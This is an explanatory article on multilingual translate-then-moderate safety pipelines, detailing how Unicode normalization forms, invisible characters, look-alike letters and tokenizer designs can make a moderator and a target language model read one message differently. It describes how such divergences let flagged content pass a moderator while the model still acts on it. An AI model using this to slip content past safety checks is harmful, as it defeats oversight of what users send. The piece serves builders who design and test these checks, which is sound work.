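# How Unicode and tokenization differences make a translator and a language model read the same text differently

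## What is a translate-then-moderate pipeline, and how can its parts disagree about one message?

A translate-then-moderate pipeline is a safety check for AI systems that take messages in many languages. A translator turns each message into another language, usually English. A moderator then classifies the translation and either blocks the message or lets it through. The target model, the large language model that answers the user, receives each allowed message in its original form, because the user wants a reply to what they wrote, in the same language.

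The moderator and the target model therefore work from different texts, which usually carry the same meaning. But every component has a front end, a stage that cleans the text and splits it into pieces before the neural network processes it, and front ends differ. Some delete invisible characters. Others strip accents or replace letters missing from their vocabulary with a placeholder. These differences can cause a divergence, where two components extract different content from the same message. The moderator may then judge an English text that lacks something the target model still has.

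### Why builders translate first

Safety classifiers learn from labelled examples, and much of the labelled material is in English. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) lists the training data of five earlier classifiers, including 86,800 examples for WildGuard, all in English. The paper also tests the classifiers on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts for testing toxicity detection. WildGuard reached an F1 score of 65.4 on English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian as a group, and 34.3 on French, Hindi and Swahili. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags; 100 is perfect.) The errors tend to be unsafe prompts that the classifier misses. According to *SingGuard* (2026), a paper on another such classifier, several models keep their precision high outside English by flagging too little.

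Not all classifiers show this gap, and it may be closing. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) compiles scores for many classifiers. On prompts, Llama Guard 3 scores 79.4 in English and 68.0 across 17 languages, while PolyGuard-Qwen, built for multilingual use, scores 87.0 and 87.1. The English and multilingual scores come from different test sets, so the differences are only a rough guide. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the new multilingual classifiers. Developers report that one covers 17 languages and another 119, but much of the training data is machine-translated English safety data, and the independent evaluations the paper cites still find weak spots, such as low accuracy in Tagalog. Commercial products make similar distinctions. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* marks Arabic and Dutch as "optimized and supported" but Catalan and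 Bengali only as "supported".

A developer who has a good English classifier and users who write in Bengali can either train a new classifier or put a translator in front of the old one. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared these options on ten sets of human-written comments in 17 languages. It scored each pipeline by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The best translating pipeline beat the best off-the-shelf classifier in 13 of 16 languages. Where a classifier had been trained on data from the same source as the test, translating did better in only three of seven.

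The first comparison slightly overstates the benefit of translation, because the researchers could pick the best of many translator and classifier combinations. When they used the same multilingual classifier throughout, translating first still gave better results in 12 of 16 languages. The benefit grew with the quality of the translation. The texts were public comments rather than requests to a chatbot, but translating first seems a reasonable choice for a builder without labelled data in the user's language.

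However, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) point out in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that translation errors propagate to the classifier, and that a translator can introduce toxic content or obscure it. They advise builders to treat translation as a design choice with its own consequences rather than as a neutral preparatory step.

### X-Guard, step by step

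Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, describe one such system in full. It has three modules.

The first is a language router. It splits the message into sentences, or into chunks of words if that isn't enough, and identifies the language of each piece with langdetect, an open-source library. It then joins neighbouring pieces in the same language into blocks. The router sends English text straight to the safety check and everything else to the translator. If a message mixes languages, the router sends it to the translator block by block.

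The translator is a version of mBART-50, a neural model that could already translate 49 languages into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that such models had seen little harmful text in training and would translate it badly, so they took about 39,000 responses from two safety datasets, translated them into 132 languages with Google's translation service, and fine-tuned mBART on a million of the resulting pairs. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 22.6 to 39.7 for the languages mBART already covered and from 3.6 to 19.1, which is still low, for the new ones.

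The third module is the moderator, a language model with three billion parameters that writes a short assessment, then a label of safe or unsafe, then the category of any violation. It works only on the English text.

X-Guard labelled 97.2% of English test items correctly, but only 70.4% of more than 65,000 items made by translating 500 responses into 132 languages. The moderator is the same in both tests, so the 27-point drop must arise before the text reaches it, through the routing, the translation back into English, or errors introduced when the test items were translated out of English. The overall figure does not separate these causes. On a small test of 100 prompts that mixed several languages, X-Guard labelled 83% correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3, which reads the original directly.

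### What a computer stores when someone types a word

To see how two components can read one message differently, take the word *maní*, which means "peanut" in much of Latin America.

On the screen, *maní* consists of four glyphs, the shapes that a font draws. A computer stores the word as code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. The usual spelling has four: U+006D for *m*, U+0061 for *a*, U+006E for *n* and U+00ED for *í*. Unicode also allows a spelling with five, in which the last letter is a plain *i*, U+0069, followed by a separate accent, U+0301. A reader sees the same word in both cases.

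Software stores and transmits code points as bytes, nearly always in UTF-8. The first spelling takes five bytes, because *í* needs two, and the second takes six. A program that compares the bytes therefore treats the two spellings as different words.

A neural network takes in numbers rather than letters, so the front end must also convert the text. Normalization gives sequences that Unicode treats as equivalent a single representation, so both spellings of *maní* can end up with the same code points. Tokenization splits the text into tokens, which are units from the model's fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. One model's vocabulary may contain *maní* whole, while another may have only *man* and *í*. A third may have no entry for *í*, and its tokenizer may insert an unknown token, a placeholder that does not identify the text it replaces. That model's network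 has to infer the word from context.

### Two paths from one message

Let *x* be the original bytes of a message. The translator's front end, *a*, prepares them and the translator *T* renders the result in English. The moderator *C* then gives its verdict on that English text:

C(T(a(x)))

The target model *M* has its own front end, *b*, and receives the same bytes directly:

M(b(x))

The first expression guarantees nothing about the second. The moderator judges T(a(x)), but the system applies that verdict to x. In a design like X-Guard, when the router labels a text as English, the text skips the translator and the moderator's own front end takes the place of *a*.

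A message slips past the check because of a divergence only if three things hold together.

1. The front ends keep different content. Something survives in b(x) that is missing from a(x), or that reaches the translator in pieces it cannot interpret.
2. The moderator needed that content. With it, the verdict would have been "unsafe"; without it, the verdict is "safe".
3. The target model can still recover the content and act on it.

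For example, suppose a bakery runs a chatbot but wants staff to answer any message about peanuts, so the moderator has to flag those messages. A customer asks, "¿La torta lleva maní?" ("Does the cake contain peanuts?").

| What reaches the translator | What reaches the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole question | The whole question | The moderator flags it, correctly |
| The question without *maní* | The whole question | Missed: the chatbot answers a question about peanuts |
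| The question without its opening "¿" | The whole question | The moderator flags it, correctly |
| The question without *maní* | The question without *maní* | The moderator passes it, but the chatbot has no question about peanuts to answer |

In the third row, the front ends differ, but the verdict is unaffected because it did not depend on the punctuation. In the fourth row, the change has ruined both readings. The moderator has passed a message it should have flagged, but nothing the rule was meant to catch has reached the chatbot. A researcher who looks only at the moderator would count a miss, so a fair measurement also has to run the target model and check how it interpreted the message. This third condition is a matter of degree, because a capable language model may work out a damaged word from context when a smaller translator cannot.

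Divergence can also cause the moderator to flag harmless messages. Suppose that the translator's front end strips accents and capitals, and that a customer named Mani orders a cake. The name is now identical to the stripped form of "maní", a Spanish word for peanut. If the translator picks "peanut", the moderator flags an order that never mentioned one, even though the target model would have read the name correctly. More generally, the moderator may block a message whenever the translator's side contains something that the target model's side does not. These errors can affect ordinary users who, like this customer, have done nothing unusual.

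Even when the moderator does miss a harmful message, only one check has failed. The target model is itself trained to refuse harmful requests, and some systems also inspect its reply. It is hard to predict how much the model's refusals will help in a particular language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. The failure rate was highest in English for 22 configurations, although models are usually expected to refuse less reliably in other languages. Most of those 22 were from the Grok family, so the pattern depends on the model.

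The first path can also end with a human reviewer. Alibaba Cloud offers a moderation service that detects a text's language, applies a matching model, and returns an English translation for manual review. If the translator drops a word, a reviewer who relies on the English won't see it.

### Ordinary mistranslation

Translators also make ordinary mistakes, which are different from divergences. In a mistranslation, both components receive the same words in a form they can process, but the translator renders them badly. In the notation above, a(x) and b(x) agree and the error is in *T*. In a divergence, the translator may perfectly translate what it received, but information was already lost in *a*.

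X-Guard, by Upadhayay and Behzadan, gives a clear example of the first kind. A message in Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, was about a plan to burn down local government offices. The English translation began with the situation in the Gaza Strip and went on to relocating a district office. It lost most of the meaning but kept the idea of deliberate damage to a building, which the verdict depended on, and the moderator labelled the message unsafe. The second condition applies to mistranslation as well as to divergence.

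A translator that is a general-purpose language model may also refuse to translate a toxic message, so the moderator receives the refusal instead of the translated message. *Translate, then Detect* found this with Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning the model on translation lowered the refusal rate in every language tested. These refusals, too, can occur even when the front ends agree completely.

Retyping the message in standard characters, with the usual accents and spacing, and translating it again can often show which of the two faults occurred. If the translation is still wrong, the translator cannot handle those words and needs better training or a replacement. If the translation is now right, the problem was how the original text was encoded, and a better translator behind the same front end may not help. Token splits make the distinction somewhat less clear, because a front end can keep every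 letter of a word but cut it into pieces that were rare in the network's training data. The content is then present in a(x), but the translator cannot use it. If the target model's tokenizer handles the same word well, the user gets the same result as if the translator's front end had deleted it.

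## What does Unicode normalization change, and what does it leave alone?

If the translator and the target model apply the same form of Unicode normalization, the two spellings of *maní* no longer make them read the text differently. But normalization only merges characters that the Unicode standard defines as equivalent. It doesn't merge look-alike letters from different alphabets, and it leaves the zero-width space in place.

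### Why one letter can have several encodings

Unicode inherited two ways of encoding letters such as *ä* and *ö* from older standards. ISO 8859 gives these letters their own codes, while ISO 5426 stores a plain letter together with a separate mark. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, notes that both approaches work in practice for languages as different as Swedish and French. Swedish treats *ä* as a separate letter that comes after *z*, while in French the two dots only show that the vowel is pronounced separately.

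The Consortium had to support both approaches because it wanted accurate conversion between Unicode and the widely used older standards. It kept some plain duplicates for the same reason. For example, the ångström sign, U+212B, looks and behaves exactly like the Swedish letter *Å*, U+00C5, but older character sets listed it separately. Software can also store a written Korean syllable either as one code point or as a sequence of its consonants and vowels.

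### Canonical and compatibility equivalence

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), also known as Unicode Standard Annex 15, defines two kinds of equivalence.

Two sequences are **canonically equivalent** if they represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same when software displays them correctly. The two spellings of *í* are canonically equivalent, and so are the ångström sign and *Å*. So are a Korean syllable and its parts, and sequences that differ only in the order of their marks, if that order makes no visible difference.

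**Compatibility equivalence** is a weaker relation between sequences that represent the same abstract character or characters but may look or behave differently. Examples are a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5, the single character ¼ and the sequence 1/4, and a no-break space and an ordinary space. Depending on the text, the difference may be decorative or may affect the meaning.

The Consortium's character database records both kinds as decomposition mappings, which list what each character breaks down into. A mapping is canonical unless it has a label such as "super", "wide", "font" or "fraction", which marks it as a compatibility mapping. Decomposition leaves a character without an entry unchanged.

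The four normalization forms come from two choices: which mappings to use, and whether to put the pieces back together afterwards.

| | Canonical mappings only | Canonical and compatibility mappings |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the text in pieces | NFD | NFKD |
| Recombine the pieces | NFC | NFKC |

D stands for decomposition and C for composition. The K stands for compatibility, since C was already in use.

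### The algorithm, step by step

1. **Decompose.** The program replaces each character with its decomposition mapping and repeats this until no mapping applies. NFC and NFD use only the canonical mappings, while NFKC and NFKD use both kinds.
2. **Reorder the marks.** Every code point has a combining class, a number from 0 to 254. Letters and digits have class 0, most marks above a letter have class 230, and most marks below have class 220. Wherever two neighbours A and B satisfy class(A) > class(B) > 0, the program swaps them, and it continues until no such pair remains. Marks of the same class keep their order, because they compete for the same space and swapping them would change how they look.
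3. **Recompose.** NFD and NFKD stop after the second step. For NFC and NFKC, the program moves from left to right and tries to join each character to the nearest class-0 character before it. If Unicode has a single character that is canonically equivalent to the pair, the program substitutes it. A character in between blocks the join if its class is 0, or if its class is at least as high as that of the character the program is trying to join.

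The Vietnamese for "honey" is *mật ong*, and normalizing the letter *ậ* can involve every step. If a phone has stored it as *â* (U+00E2) followed by a separate dot below (U+0323), decomposition gives *a*, circumflex (U+0302), dot below. The circumflex has combining class 230 and the dot has 220, so the program moves the dot first. Recomposition joins *a* and the dot into *ạ* (U+1EA1), then adds the circumflex to make *ậ* (U+1EAD). If the phone had stored U+1EAD from the start, the result would be the same.

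Recomposition does not undo every decomposition. The ångström sign turns into the letter *Å* and stays that way. The Consortium also excludes a fixed list of letters from recomposition, mainly from Indian scripts, Tibetan and Hebrew. The Hindi letter क़, U+0958, splits into क and a dot below it, and stays as two code points even under NFC. So NFC does not guarantee one code point per letter, and a program that counts code points may get a different length for a Hindi word than a reader would.

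Joining two normalized texts can also produce text that isn't normalized. If one piece ends in *a* and the next begins with a combining circumflex, the joined text is not in NFC even though both pieces are. A program that splits a message and later reassembles it therefore has to normalize again around the joins.

### Five characters under the four forms

The letter *é* (U+00E9) canonically decomposes into *e* (U+0065) and a combining acute accent (U+0301). Nothing needs reordering because there is only one mark. NFD and NFKD keep these two code points separate, while NFC and NFKC recombine them into U+00E9.

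The ligature *ﬁ*, U+FB01, is a single character for the two letters *f* and *i*. It has only a compatibility mapping, so NFC and NFD leave the ligature unchanged, while NFKC and NFKD replace it with the two letters. NFKC does not restore the ligature in its last step, because recomposition uses only canonical equivalents.

The full-width letter *Ａ*, U+FF21, is a Latin *A* as wide as a Chinese character, and the superscript ⁵, U+2075, is a raised digit. Both have compatibility mappings, labelled "wide" and "super", so NFKC and NFKD turn them into a plain *A* and 5.

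Korean syllables are a special case. Unicode has 11,172 of them, in such a regular order that the Unicode Consortium gives a formula instead of a table. The syllables start at U+AC00. There are 19 initial consonants, and each can combine with 21 vowels and 28 endings (27 final consonants, or none), which makes 588 syllables per initial consonant. The syllable 한 (*han*), U+D55C, is 10,588 places after the start:

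10,588 = 18 × 588 + 0 × 28 + 4

The syllable has initial consonant 18, vowel 0 and ending 4, counting from zero. The program adds these numbers to U+1100 for the consonant, U+1161 for the vowel and U+11A7 for the ending, which gives U+1112 (*h*), U+1161 (*a*) and U+11AB (*n*). Recomposition reverses this arithmetic. The decomposed syllable takes nine bytes in UTF-8 instead of three.

A programmer can easily mishandle U+11A7. The count of endings starts there, with ending 0 meaning "no final consonant", but the code point also belongs to a real character, an old Korean vowel. A program that treated it as an ending would add zero to the syllable before it and silently discard the vowel. Debian's *NormalizationTest.txt*, a test file for a Haskell library, checks that the vowel survives in all four forms.

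The table gives the results for these characters, the Hindi letter, and two characters that normalization does not repair.

| Original | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é (U+00E9) | unchanged | U+0065 U+0301 | unchanged | U+0065 U+0301 |
| e and accent (U+0065 U+0301) | U+00E9 | unchanged | U+00E9 | unchanged |
| ﬁ (U+FB01) | unchanged | unchanged | U+0066 U+0069 | U+0066 U+0069 |
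| Ａ (U+FF21) | unchanged | unchanged | U+0041 | U+0041 |
| ⁵ (U+2075) | unchanged | unchanged | U+0035 | U+0035 |
| 한 (U+D55C) | unchanged | U+1112 U+1161 U+11AB | unchanged | U+1112 U+1161 U+11AB |
| क़ (U+0958) | U+0915 U+093C | U+0915 U+093C | U+0915 U+093C | U+0915 U+093C |
| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Zero-width space (U+200B) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

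Normalization leaves much ordinary text unchanged. All four forms preserve unaccented English, and NFC also preserves the Latin-1 range, which covers the usual one-code-point letters of Spanish, French and German. If one component uses NFC and the other doesn't normalize, most Spanish messages will still reach both in the same form.

If one component uses NFC and the other uses NFKC, they will receive different code points for every ligature, full-width letter and superscript. Applying NFC after NFKC does not restore the original characters, because any series of normalizations that includes a compatibility form gives the same result as a single compatibility normalization.

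### What NFKC loses

Suppose a customer asks the bakery's chatbot about a recipe with "2¼ cups of flour". NFKC replaces ¼ with a 1, a fraction slash and a 4, so the text now reads "21⁄4 cups", and twenty-one quarters is 5¼ cups. NFKC also changes superscripts, turning "10⁵ yeast cells" into "105 yeast cells". The new text looks normal and contains little sign of the error for a translator or language model to detect.

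The Unicode Consortium warns that the compatibility forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares them to converting text to capitals, which helps a program find the core meaning of a word but is not always appropriate. Mathematicians sometimes use different styles of the same letter for different quantities, and NFKC replaces them all with the plain letter. A formatted document can record a superscript in its markup before NFKC removes the special character, but a plain chat message has no markup.

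How much this matters depends on the task. A wrong quantity usually won't stop a moderator from deciding whether a message is about baking, but a chatbot asked to double the recipe needs the right quantity.

NFC and NFD lose far less information than NFKC and NFKD. They erase the difference between the ångström sign and *Å*, and no program can recover it from the normalized text, but the Unicode Consortium defines the two as the same character. None of the four forms removes accents. NFD and NFKD separate accents from their letters, and a program can then delete them in another step, which a later section covers.

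### What none of the four forms repairs

The Cyrillic letter *а* (U+0430) looks the same as the Latin *a* (U+0061) in most fonts, but Unicode treats them as different characters. According to the Unicode Consortium, letters from different scripts stay distinct even where they match in meaning, pronunciation or appearance. The Cyrillic letter has no decomposition mapping, so all four normalization forms leave it unchanged, and *maní* written with it still differs from ordinary *maní*. Merging the two letters would turn normal Russian text into a mixture of two alphabets. A separate Unicode mapping, explained in a later section, handles look-alikes.

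The zero-width space, U+200B, marks a possible line break without showing a gap. It is useful in Khmer and Thai, which don't normally put spaces between words. It has no decomposition mapping, so all four normalization forms leave it unchanged.

A zero-width space can stop normalization from combining the characters around it. It has combining class 0, and a class-0 character between a letter and its accent blocks recomposition, so NFC leaves the two apart. A program that deletes invisible characters should therefore do so before it normalizes, or normalize again afterwards.

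A developer who reads that a component "normalizes its input to NFKC" knows how it treats ligatures, widths and superscripts, but not how it treats look-alike letters or invisible characters. Two components that both use NFKC can handle these differently if one has an extra cleaning step.

### NFKC_Casefold

Unicode also has a more aggressive mapping called NFKC_Casefold. It is not a fifth normalization form. The Unicode Consortium designed it for comparing identifiers, such as usernames or the names of variables in a program, where differences in capitals or letter width should not count. It combines three changes:

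- It replaces characters with their compatibility equivalents, as NFKC does.
- It folds case, which for most letters means converting capitals to lower case.
- It deletes default-ignorable code points, the characters that software should normally leave invisible unless it has specific support for them. They include the zero-width space, the zero-width joiner and the soft hyphen.

The program then normalizes the result to NFC so that a letter and an accent can combine if an invisible character previously separated them.

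When the word *ＭＡＮÍ* has three full-width capitals and a zero-width space in the middle, NFKC changes the full-width letters to ordinary capitals, giving *MANÍ*, but keeps the zero-width space. NFKC_Casefold also removes that space and lowercases the letters, giving *maní*. It does not merge alphabets, so a Cyrillic letter in the word would remain Cyrillic.

NFKC_Casefold loses more information from running text than NFKC does. Case folding turns the German *ß* into *ss*, so *Maße* ("dimensions") and *Masse* ("mass") both become *masse*. In Turkish, capital *I* is the uppercase form of the dotless *ı*, but default folding turns it into the dotted *i*. The Consortium leaves such cases to language-specific rules. The customer named Mani from the previous section would lose her capital letter, but her name would remain distinct from *maní* ("peanut") because NFKC_Casefold keeps the accent. Deleting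 the invisible characters can also do harm, because Persian and several Indian languages use some of them in normal spelling.

### Why two Unicode versions can disagree

The Consortium keeps adding characters to Unicode, but its *Unicode® Technical Stability Policies* limit what else it may change, so that old text keeps working. Since version 4.1, they have strictly guaranteed that a string normalizes to the same result in any two versions that have both assigned every character in it.

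To keep this promise, the Consortium has to restrict new combinations. Suppose it added a single character for *Q* with a caron, the small hook in *č*. People can already write that letter as *Q* plus a separate mark. If NFC started to join the two, existing NFC text containing them would no longer be in NFC. NFC would therefore keep the two-part spelling and never produce the new character.

The guarantee does not cover characters that only one of the two versions has. A library treats a code point that is unassigned in its version as a character with combining class 0 and no decomposition mapping, so it leaves the code point unchanged. A newer library may have a mapping for it.

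Libraries built on different versions of Unicode can normalize the same text differently. For example, Unicode 16.0 introduced the script Kirat Rai, in which some vowel signs can be written either as one character or as a sequence of simpler ones. If the simple signs A and B combine into AB, a library built on version 15 leaves A followed by B unchanged under NFC, while a library built on version 16 returns AB. Both follow their version of the standard correctly, but a translator and a target model that used different libraries would receive different code points for the same word. A newly added decorative letter could cause a similar mismatch under NFKC, because the newer library would turn it into an ordinary letter and the older one would keep it.

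Shortcuts in existing code can also fail on the new scripts. Kirat Rai, for example, has two signs, call them A and B, that combine into a single sign BB when B follows B, and into a single sign ABB when A is followed by two Bs. Given A, B, B, a library that looks only at the last two signs may produce A followed by BB instead of ABB. The Unicode Consortium warns about this error and publishes test data that catches it. Two libraries can therefore normalize the same text differently even when both are described as supporting the same Unicode version.

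Old and new libraries should rarely disagree, since most new characters, including new emoji, have no decomposition mapping, so both leave them unchanged. People who write in recently added scripts are the most likely to run into a disagreement.

A system that needs complete certainty can use a stricter procedure, the Consortium's Normalization Process for Stabilized Strings. It stops with an error at any character missing from the library's version of Unicode. Text that passes will never change when normalized again to the same form under any other version. An outdated library will also reject harmless messages, such as one with an emoji from this year's phones.

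NFKC_Casefold has a weaker stability guarantee. The Consortium does not promise that the set of default-ignorable characters will stay the same, and it guarantees stable results only for strings made up of characters permitted in identifiers. However, it has reserved ranges of code points for future ignorable characters, so a library that includes these ranges can delete such characters correctly even if the Consortium assigns them after the library's release.

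## How do translators and language models turn the same characters into tokens?

Normalization is only one stage of a front end. Hugging Face's *Components*, the guide to a widely used library for building tokenizers, describes the normalizer as optional. The only required part is the algorithm that divides the text into tokens. A translator and a target model can therefore differ at several points between the characters and the numbers that reach each network.

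### The stages of a front end

1. **Normalize.** The program rewrites the characters, for example by applying NFC or converting capitals to lower case.
2. **Pre-split.** It cuts the text into chunks, usually words and punctuation marks. No token can cross the boundary between two chunks.
3. **Split into tokens.** An algorithm divides each chunk into units from the model's vocabulary.
4. **Look up.** The program replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, and often adds markers for the start and end of the text.

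The second stage can separate an accent from its letter even when the tokenizer isn't set to remove accents. llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, contains pre-split patterns for dozens of model families. The Llama 3 pattern, in *llama-vocab.cpp*, groups consecutive letters, but Unicode classifies a combining accent as a mark, not a letter. If *maní* is spelled with five code points, the pattern splits it into *mani* and a chunk that contains only the accent. The Qwen2 pattern does the same. The Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek 3 patterns group letters and marks together, so they keep the word whole.

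### How the program chooses tokens

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds tokens by joining smaller pieces. During training, a program starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary is large enough. It saves the joins as a ranked list, which the front end later applies to new text in order. If the list contains *a* + *n*, then *m* + *an*, then *man* + *í*, the word *maní* becomes one token. Without the last join, it becomes *man* and *í*.

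WordPiece, which Google used for its language model BERT, splits each word by taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches what follows, until it reaches the end.

Unigram compares whole ways of splitting the text. Every token *t* has a score, the logarithm of its probability, and the program chooses the split with the highest total:

score = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₖ)

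Suppose *maní* has a score of −12, *man* has −8 and *í* has −7. The two pieces add up to −15, which is lower than −12, so the program keeps the whole word.

All three algorithms depend on the text that developers used to build the vocabulary. A word that is common in one model's training text and rare in another's will usually be one token for the first model and several for the second, even if both use the same algorithm and normalization.

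### Four common designs

Many older translators prepare text with scripts from Moses, a translation toolkit, and then with a BPE program. The scripts standardize punctuation and separate it from words, with some rules written for particular languages. The BPE program splits the words into subword tokens. The scripts run outside the model, so whoever deploys the translator has to run the same scripts with the same settings as its developers did. If they forget one, the network receives text in a form that was rare in its training data.

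SentencePiece, a tokenizer program from Google, puts these steps in one file. SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule* lists five built-in rules. The default, nmt_nfkc, combines NFKC with extra treatment of spaces. The others are plain NFKC, a version of each that also folds case, and "identity", which changes nothing. The training program stores the chosen rule in the model file, and SentencePiece applies it whenever someone uses that file. Developers can train SentencePiece on raw sentences and, according to the project's overview, don't need to run Moses first. The built-in normalization can make older scripts redundant. A user of OPUS-MT, a collection of open translation models, pointed out on GitHub that SentencePiece's default rule already did part of the work of the project's separate preprocessing script.

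Despite the names of these rules, SentencePiece does not fully implement NFKC, according to its documentation, because of a limitation in its normalization algorithm. The algorithm moves through the text from left to right and, at each point, applies the longest matching entry from a fixed table of replacements. One sample entry replaces *A*, a circumflex and a grave accent with the single character *Ầ* (U+1EA6). The full Unicode procedure can sort any number of marks before recombining them, whereas a finite table covers only the sequences it lists. Text with unusually stacked or ordered marks may therefore normalize differently in SentencePiece than in a standard NFKC library, although ordinary accented text should not.

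According to Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, the BERT normalizer's default settings remove control characters, replace every kind of whitespace with an ordinary space, put spaces around Chinese characters and convert the text to lower case. Lowercasing also strips accents, which a later section covers, unless the developer sets the accent option separately. The normalizer has no compatibility step, so it leaves the ligature *ﬁ* as it is and turns a full-width capital into a full-width small letter instead of an ordinary one. Developers have built many classifiers on BERT, so this normalizer is most likely to appear in a moderator. It matters particularly when a router classifies a message as English and sends it straight to the moderator.

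Byte-level BPE, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-2, starts from bytes instead of characters. There are only 256 possible bytes, compared with more than 130,000 Unicode characters, so a vocabulary that includes all 256 can represent any text. The program then joins frequent byte sequences into longer tokens. Since no character can fall outside the vocabulary, developers have less need to normalize, and many don't. The two spellings of *maní* then reach the network as different inputs.

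### What current models apply

In *UTF-8 Plumbing*, Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) sorted open and commercial language models by tokenizer and found two designs. Byte-level tokenizers allow tokens made of any bytes, even bytes that form only part of a character. Byte-fallback tokenizers use tokens made of whole characters. They also have one token for each byte, which they use only for text that the other tokens cannot represent.

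The table combines their classification with llama.cpp's code as of May 2026. The multilingual translators NLLB-200 (Meta), mBART-50 (Meta) and MADLAD-400 (Google) all use SentencePiece.

| Models | Text outside the vocabulary | Unicode normalization | An accent stored separately from its letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBART-50, NLLB-200, MADLAD-400 | Unknown token, or single bytes if the developer enabled byte fallback | The rule in the model file; nmt_nfkc by default | nmt_nfkc joins the usual combinations |
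| Llama 1 and 2, Gemma 1 to 3 | Byte fallback | None in llama.cpp's splitting code | No pre-split, so the vocabulary decides |
| Gemma 4 | Byte fallback | Replaces spaces with a visible mark | Stays in the same chunk |
| Llama 3, Qwen2 | Byte-level | None in llama.cpp's splitting code | Pre-split cuts it off |
| Qwen3.5, DeepSeek 3 | Byte-level | None in llama.cpp's splitting code | Stays in the same chunk |

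The entry for the translators is less certain than the others because it relies on a default, and a developer may have trained a particular release's tokenizer with another rule. Anyone who runs one of these translators can check with spm_normalize, a SentencePiece command that applies the rule in a model file to a piece of text. If *ﬁ* comes back as two letters, the file contains some form of NFKC.

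Tokenizer designs can also change within a model family. Eight of the ten families that Firestone and colleagues classified kept the same design. Llama moved from byte fallback to byte-level tokens in its third generation, when Meta replaced SentencePiece with a vocabulary derived from one of OpenAI's. Phi-3 uses Llama 2's byte-fallback vocabulary, although the other Phi models are byte-level. Upgrading the target model may therefore change how it tokenizes unusual characters, even if the translator stays the same.

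It is unclear which design helps a model more with rare text. Firestone and colleagues know of no experiment that compares byte-level and byte-fallback tokenizers in otherwise identical models, and suggest that training two large models to test this would cost too much.

### Unknown tokens and byte fallback

When text contains something outside the vocabulary, a front end can fail with an error, drop that part or replace it, for example with an unknown token. If a rare surname and a new emoji are each replaced with the same unknown token, the network receives the same input for both.

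How much text the unknown token replaces depends on the algorithm. Firestone and colleagues give the example of an Old Church Slavonic word for "many-eyed" that contains *ꙮ*, a letter drawn with many eyes that appears in a single fifteenth-century manuscript. Suppose a vocabulary has every letter of the word except this one.

- WordPiece, as llama.cpp implements it, gives up on the word when it reaches the missing letter. It discards the tokens it has already found and replaces the whole word with one unknown token.
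- Unigram replaces only the missing letter. If several missing characters stand side by side, llama.cpp merges them into a single unknown token, so the network cannot tell how many there were.
- A byte-fallback tokenizer replaces the letter with its bytes. Gemma 3 divides the word into eight tokens: five made of ordinary letters, and three for the bytes EA, 99 and AE.

Unigram uses the unknown token only as a last resort. llama.cpp scores it ten points below the lowest-scoring ordinary token. If the vocabulary has no separate entry for *í* but does have *maní*, the whole word scores far better than *man* followed by an unknown token, so the *í* is preserved.

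A translator can handle an unknown token in three main ways. If *maní* becomes unknown in the question "¿La torta lleva maní?", the network may leave the word out and produce "Does the cake have any?" It may guess from the context and produce "Does the cake have chocolate?", which reads well and gives the moderator no hint of a problem. Or it may put an unknown token in the translation. Some translation programs then copy the original word into that position, producing "Does the cake have maní?", which preserves the content the moderator needs but requires them to recognize the Spanish word.

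Byte-level and byte-fallback models keep every byte of the text that reaches their tokenizers, so they can at least distinguish rare words from one another and copy them into the reply. But they may still fail to interpret bytes that were rare in their training data. A later section reports tests of how well models handle such bytes.

### One sentence through two front ends

Suppose that a customer of the bakery writes:

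Quiero galletas ﬁnas ＳＩＮ maní

This means "I want thin biscuits WITHOUT peanuts". The word *ﬁnas* begins with the ligature U+FB01, *ＳＩＮ* has three full-width letters, and the accent on *maní* is a separate code point, U+0301. The message has 30 code points and takes 39 bytes.

One front end is SentencePiece with nmt_nfkc normalization, and the other is byte-level BPE with Llama 3's pre-split pattern and no normalization. To keep the comparison simple, both have a small invented vocabulary that contains the ordinary spellings of the five words, *mani* without an accent, the fragment *nas*, a space and all 256 byte values. ▁ stands for a space.

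| Stage | SentencePiece with nmt_nfkc | Byte-level BPE without normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Normalize | Quiero galletas finas SIN maní, with *í* as one code point | No change |
| Pre-split | ▁Quiero▁galletas▁finas▁SIN▁maní, still in one piece | Six chunks: Quiero, ▁galletas, ▁ﬁnas, ▁ＳＩＮ, ▁mani, and the accent alone |
| Tokens for *Quiero galletas* | ▁Quiero, ▁galletas | Quiero, ▁galletas |
| Tokens for *ﬁnas* | ▁finas | ▁, EF, AC, 81, nas |
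| Tokens for *ＳＩＮ* | ▁SIN | ▁, EF, BC, B3, EF, BC, A9, EF, BC, AE |
| Tokens for *maní* | ▁maní | ▁mani, CC, 81 |
| Total | 5 tokens | 20 tokens |

The last stage replaces each token with its number. The translator's network receives the same five numbers as it would if the message were in ordinary characters. The language model's network receives 20, most of them for single bytes. A large real vocabulary probably has longer tokens for some of these sequences, so it would need fewer numbers.

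A program could rebuild the original message exactly from the 20 tokens, but only the normalized version from the five. Here, the front end that loses information makes the message easier to read and keeps the customer's capitals and accent. If the chatbot misreads *ＳＩＮ*, the customer may get a wrong answer even though the translation was perfect.

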